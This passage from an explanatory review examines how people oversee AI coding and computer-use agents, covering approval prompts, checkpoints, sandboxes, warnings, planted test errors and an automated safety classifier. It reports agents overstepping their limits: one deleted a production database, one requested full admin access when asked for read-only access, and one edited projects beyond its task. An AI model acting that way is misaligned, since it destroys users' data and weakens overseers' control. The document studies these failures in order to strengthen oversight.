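C is the time the check takes. P is the probability that all the steps since i are right, and T*(j) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task. The sum covers every step m that might contain the first error, and Q(m) is the probability that it does. D(m) is the time to find that error, F the time to explain the correction, and R(m) the time to redo steps m to j. A program works backwards from the end of the task and picks the checks that give the lowest total expected time.

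Suppose a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each and the agent makes a mistake in step 2. With a single check at the end, it has to redo nine steps, which takes 180 seconds. With a check after step 3, it redoes only two, which takes 40 seconds. If the mistake comes in step 10, the check after step 3 only adds time.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with chosen checks and 265 seconds with one check at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. Chosen checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the chosen checks.

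These results concern time and preference; Zhou and colleagues did not report how many errors people let through. Their formula assumes that someone who checks a wrong result will recognise it, but in the preliminary study people failed to find the error in five of 40 runs. In the main experiment, six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, which gave participants good reason to look closely. A user who has passed a hundred checkpoints without finding an error may approve the next one without looking closely.

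The schedule can also conflict with what users expect. Many participants considered the shopping task trivial and wanted few checks, although the agent often failed at it.

A restricted workspace removes the need for most approvals. For example, the agent might work freely on a copy of the project, with no access to the network or other files. This lowers L, so the user can safely pay less attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of practitioners were more willing to grant permissions in a controlled environment, and three of the 18 interviewees said they paid less attention to requests there.

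Relaxing is sensible only if the boundary holds and is in the right place. In 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a workspace that gave it write access to the live system during development. A tighter boundary can stop the agent from doing its job, for example by preventing it from downloading a program it needs. Users who keep clicking "always allow" gradually widen the boundary, and Wang and colleagues found no product with a principled way of narrowing it again. An agent can also do unwanted things inside the boundary. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well.

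*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes a related way to lower L by having agents prefer reversible actions. An agent could draft an email instead of sending it, or move a file to the recycle bin instead of erasing it. The user still has to notice a mistake eventually, but has longer to do so.

### Asking better

Prompts usually show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. Zhong and colleagues attribute some of the harm in the incidents they collected to this practice. The developer who allowed every "sed -i" command might have paid more attention to a prompt that read "changes the address of the live customer database, in a file outside this project, with no backup". This wording raises c, because she can recognise the danger, and lowers k, because she needs less time.

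Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts also show whether and how an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be. In their survey, 69% of practitioners were less likely to allow deletions than other requests. But deleting a file matters much less if version control can restore it than if it is the only copy. The researchers did not test the proposed prompts. They would need software that can predict an action's effects, which is difficult when a script's actions are determined only as it runs. Wrongly labelling an action as reversible would be worse than not labelling it.

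Actions that look safe individually can be dangerous in combination. An agent with permission to read a client's file and send messages, for example, may leak the file by doing one after the other. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links the proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. In its experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four screens. One screen listed the history chronologically and another organised the same facts by consequence, so comparing them can separate the effect of organising information from the effect of adding more. The experiment also included unsafe and legitimate requests, which matters because a screen that made everything look suspicious would replace overreliance with underreliance. However, 12 decisions gave participants little opportunity to habituate.

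Many chatbots display a general notice that they can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed how people respond to plausible but false answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, such a notice did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

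More specific information looks more promising. In one study in the review, which covered three kinds of task, descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect its errors and rely on it appropriately. The clerk's program made all its errors on foreign-currency invoices. If a notice said that the program often misjudges foreign currencies, she would know which few invoices were worth reading, whereas a general notice would give her no reason to read one rather than another.

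Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, and note that most studies measured only reliance. A person can doubt an answer but never check it, or check it and miss the error. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. Evidence on specific warnings is still limited. To give such warnings, the maker has to find out where the system fails, admit it to customers, and revise the warning after each update, since an outdated warning could lead people to check the wrong cases.

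Designers can also vary how a warning looks. In the experiment by Vance and colleagues, students' caution declined more slowly when the warnings varied. But new colours do not help someone judge a command she can't understand.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think about a decision themselves. It might require users to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, impose a delay, or show the advice only on request. A variant in a more recent experiment, also covered by Blanchard and colleagues, gives advice that implies the answer but leaves the user to work out the last step.

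In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with people making decisions about nutrition. It reduced overreliance on wrong AI suggestions, but people liked it less. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction might therefore reject the one that protects customers best.

Measures that reduce overreliance may also make people less willing to follow good advice, so they do not necessarily improve judgement. In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, asking people for their own answer first seems to have corrected how much they relied on the AI without helping them recognise its mistakes.

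A developer can't easily give a "first answer" to a command she hasn't seen. A product could instead ask which files she expects the next change to affect, then point out any others. Answering would take effort, so the question would suit a few risky actions better than routine ones. Even a ten-second delay on 200 requests a day adds up to 33 minutes, and extra time doesn't guarantee extra thought. In Yan's experiment on user-written rules, the group that approved the most overreach also spent slightly longer on each prompt.

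Users who dislike a safeguard can often avoid it. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. A forcing function that leads more people to turn off these checks could reduce the number of errors caught, even if it works well for those who leave them on.

### Prompts about risk during a chat

People also accept wrong answers from chatbots, where there is usually no approval step. *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that flags possible problems during a conversation. After each answer, the extension sends the latest exchange and part of the earlier conversation to a second language model, by default one from a different company than the chatbot's. The second model checks for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, flattery and facts the chatbot may have invented. A small label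 then appears under the answer. If the model has found a problem, the user can click the label for an explanation, and the extension highlights the relevant passage.

Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, and they found the extension clear and not very disruptive. But greater awareness did not necessarily lead to a noticeable change in behaviour. One participant did report putting less emotion into their messages after noticing how often the chatbot flattered them.

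After two weeks with a tool that points out risks, people may well say they are more aware of those risks, even if they are no better at spotting wrong answers. The results do not show whether they accepted fewer wrong answers.

Elangovan and colleagues tried to limit habituation by making each warning specific and tying it to a passage in the conversation. However, a label appears under every answer, even when the second model finds nothing wrong. Users could stop noticing the label, or take "no issues" as proof that an answer is correct and check it less. The extension also reduces privacy, because a second model processes the user's conversations.

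### Checking the checkers

Pilots train in simulators with deliberate faults to learn to diagnose problems as well as fly by hand. Sellen and Horvitz, in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, draw on this practice in their advice on designing AI systems. A company could plant dangerous requests among an agent's real ones and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. Researchers have used planted errors to measure how much reviewers catch, but planting them regularly to keep reviewers of AI work attentive is still only a proposal.

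Planting dangerous commands raises p, the probability that a command is dangerous. Suppose real dangers are very rare, but the company plants one dangerous command in every 200. If the reviewer values the effort of a careful reading at £0.50, and such a reading reveals the danger 80% of the time, it is worthwhile only if missing a planted command is as bad for her as losing at least £125, since 1/200 × 0.8 × £125 = £0.50. A "you missed one" message may not matter that much to her, particularly near a deadline. The company could make it matter more by including the results in performance reviews, but she might then protect herself by refusing harmless commands, so the company would have to count those refusals too.

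Individual scores would also be unreliable. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors on average can easily catch six out of ten in one month and all ten in the next, so the company would learn more from a whole team's results. The product must block every planted command that someone approves. Too many planted commands would make the agent look worse than it is, as the debugging training in *To Err Is AI!* may have done.

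Rotating reviewers is also only a proposal for AI review. Research on habituation gives it some support, since attention to security warnings partly recovered overnight in the brain-scanning study by Vance and colleagues. But switching to another agent's similar prompts may give a reviewer no rest. Each change of reviewer also loses knowledge of the project, which can lower c. A new reviewer may read every line and still not know that another team depends on a particular settings file.

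The third proposal is to give reviewers feedback on their own approval record. Showing which approvals led to harm or let a planted error through would be more useful than showing an approval rate, because even a careful reviewer approves nearly everything when the agent is good. The closest evidence comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants fixed more silent errors after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice may explain part of the gain.

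At the end of Yan's experiment, participants saw a list of the actions the agent had carried out and marked each one as fine, unwanted or uncertain. Yan used the list to collect data, but a product could show a similar one every week and offer to withdraw permissions that had led to unwanted actions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of practitioners wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done.

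Sellen and Horvitz suggest that designers look for signs of automation bias in usage data and adapt the interface in response. That would save the effort of planting errors. But a fast approval can come from an inattentive reviewer or an experienced one who recognises a safe command, so designers would still need some cases with known answers.

### Handing routine checks to software

Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code, sends each of the agent's actions to a classifier, a program that decides whether to block it. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing information chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier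 blocked it.

In a test environment, the classifier caught far more planted commands than paid testers did. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was, with 7 standing for damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also graded, from 0 to 10, how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

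Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those under manual approval contained an action of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under automated review. The rate was lower under automated review at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the safety systems flag. Suppose 10,000 sessions under each arrangement include 63 harmful ones, and the systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manually approved sessions, 6.3% of those are harmful. If they flag 2,625 automatically reviewed sessions, perhaps because agents work longer in them and more often do something unusual, only 2.4% are harmful, even though the two arrangements are equally safe. The real difference could also be larger than the one Anthropic reports.

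The comparison relies on a model to grade the sessions. If that model and the classifier tend to miss the same kinds of harmful action, the grading will leave out some of what the classifier let through, and automated review will look safer than it is. It would help to settle this if people graded a sample of sessions without knowing which arrangement applied. Users also choose their own settings, so those who approve actions manually may do different work from those who use automated review. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not say how many sessions it compared.

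Wang and colleagues argue that such decisions require human participation because a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and no model can recover the missing information. They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate the model that checks it. In April 2026, none of the 21 products they studied relied on a model alone to judge safety, which they take as evidence for their position.

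Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers four months later, which weakens the argument from industry practice. People still have a role, since users' narrower permission rules apply and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The argument about missing information is still good, but unless the user reads the question, it doesn't support asking her. A developer knows whether she minds changes to a shared settings file, but that knowledge doesn't help if she approves the change without looking.

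An older objection applies even if the classifier works well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, which they are then least prepared to handle. Sellen and Horvitz explain her argument this way: operators who mostly monitor a machine lose track of what it is doing and get out of practice, so they lose the awareness and skill they need when it fails. Sellen and Horvitz also cite a study in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour.

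Claude Code's auto mode goes back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session and the agent can't make progress. The user then has to judge an agent that keeps attempting suspicious actions, after a long period when she didn't need to follow its work.

The same problem affects errors that the classifier misses. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, would cause a loss of £1,000, and is recognisable 80% of the time. Reading a command then saves 80p on average and costs 50p. If a classifier removes 89% of the dangerous commands, reading one of the commands that are left saves only about 9p, so a sensible user stops reading them. The other 11% of dangerous commands then get through unread, and they may be harder than average to recognise.

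This does not make manual approval the better choice. Bainbridge's argument is strongest where people did the job well before automation, but most of Anthropic's testers missed the danger even when every command came to them for approval. A classifier also leaves people more time for the cases that reach them, and a prompt that appears once a day interrupts the user, while a dial on a control panel does not. It therefore matters whether people read rare prompts more carefully than frequent ones, and a company could test this by planting errors among the prompts.

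| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of whole plans | Too many prompts | He and colleagues: most people trusted flawed plans, and editing slightly lowered average quality | More mental effort; later errors get through |
| Confirmation at chosen points | Errors that surface only at the end | Zhou and colleagues: 13.5% less time; no figures on missed errors | Some lost time when errors come late |
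| Restricted workspace | Harm from actions nobody reads | Wang and colleagues: 16 of 21 products let users set limits, which does not show how well they work | Tight limits block useful work; loose ones fail |
| Showing effects and whether they can be undone | Prompts that people can't judge | Salerno and colleagues: a proposal based on what practitioners say they consider | Software must predict the effects correctly |
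| Specific warnings | Not knowing where to look | Blanchard and colleagues: promising, but few studies | The maker must find weaknesses and update the warnings |
| Cognitive forcing | Accepting advice without thinking | Buçinca and colleagues: less overreliance | Time and effort; people like it less |
| Risk prompts during a chat | Problems that users don't notice | Elangovan and colleagues: more awareness, no clear change in behaviour | A second model processes private conversations |
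| Planted errors | Reviewers who stop looking | Used to measure attention; only a proposal for improving it in AI review | Staff time; the agent may look worse than it is |
| Rotation of reviewers | Habituation to the same prompts | Only a proposal for AI review | Lost knowledge of the project |
| Feedback on one's approvals | Not knowing what one has missed | Only a proposal for AI review | Someone must establish the right answers |
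| Automated review | Routine prompts that people approve by reflex | Anthropic: serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged sessions, against 6.3% under manual approval | People are less prepared for the cases that remain |
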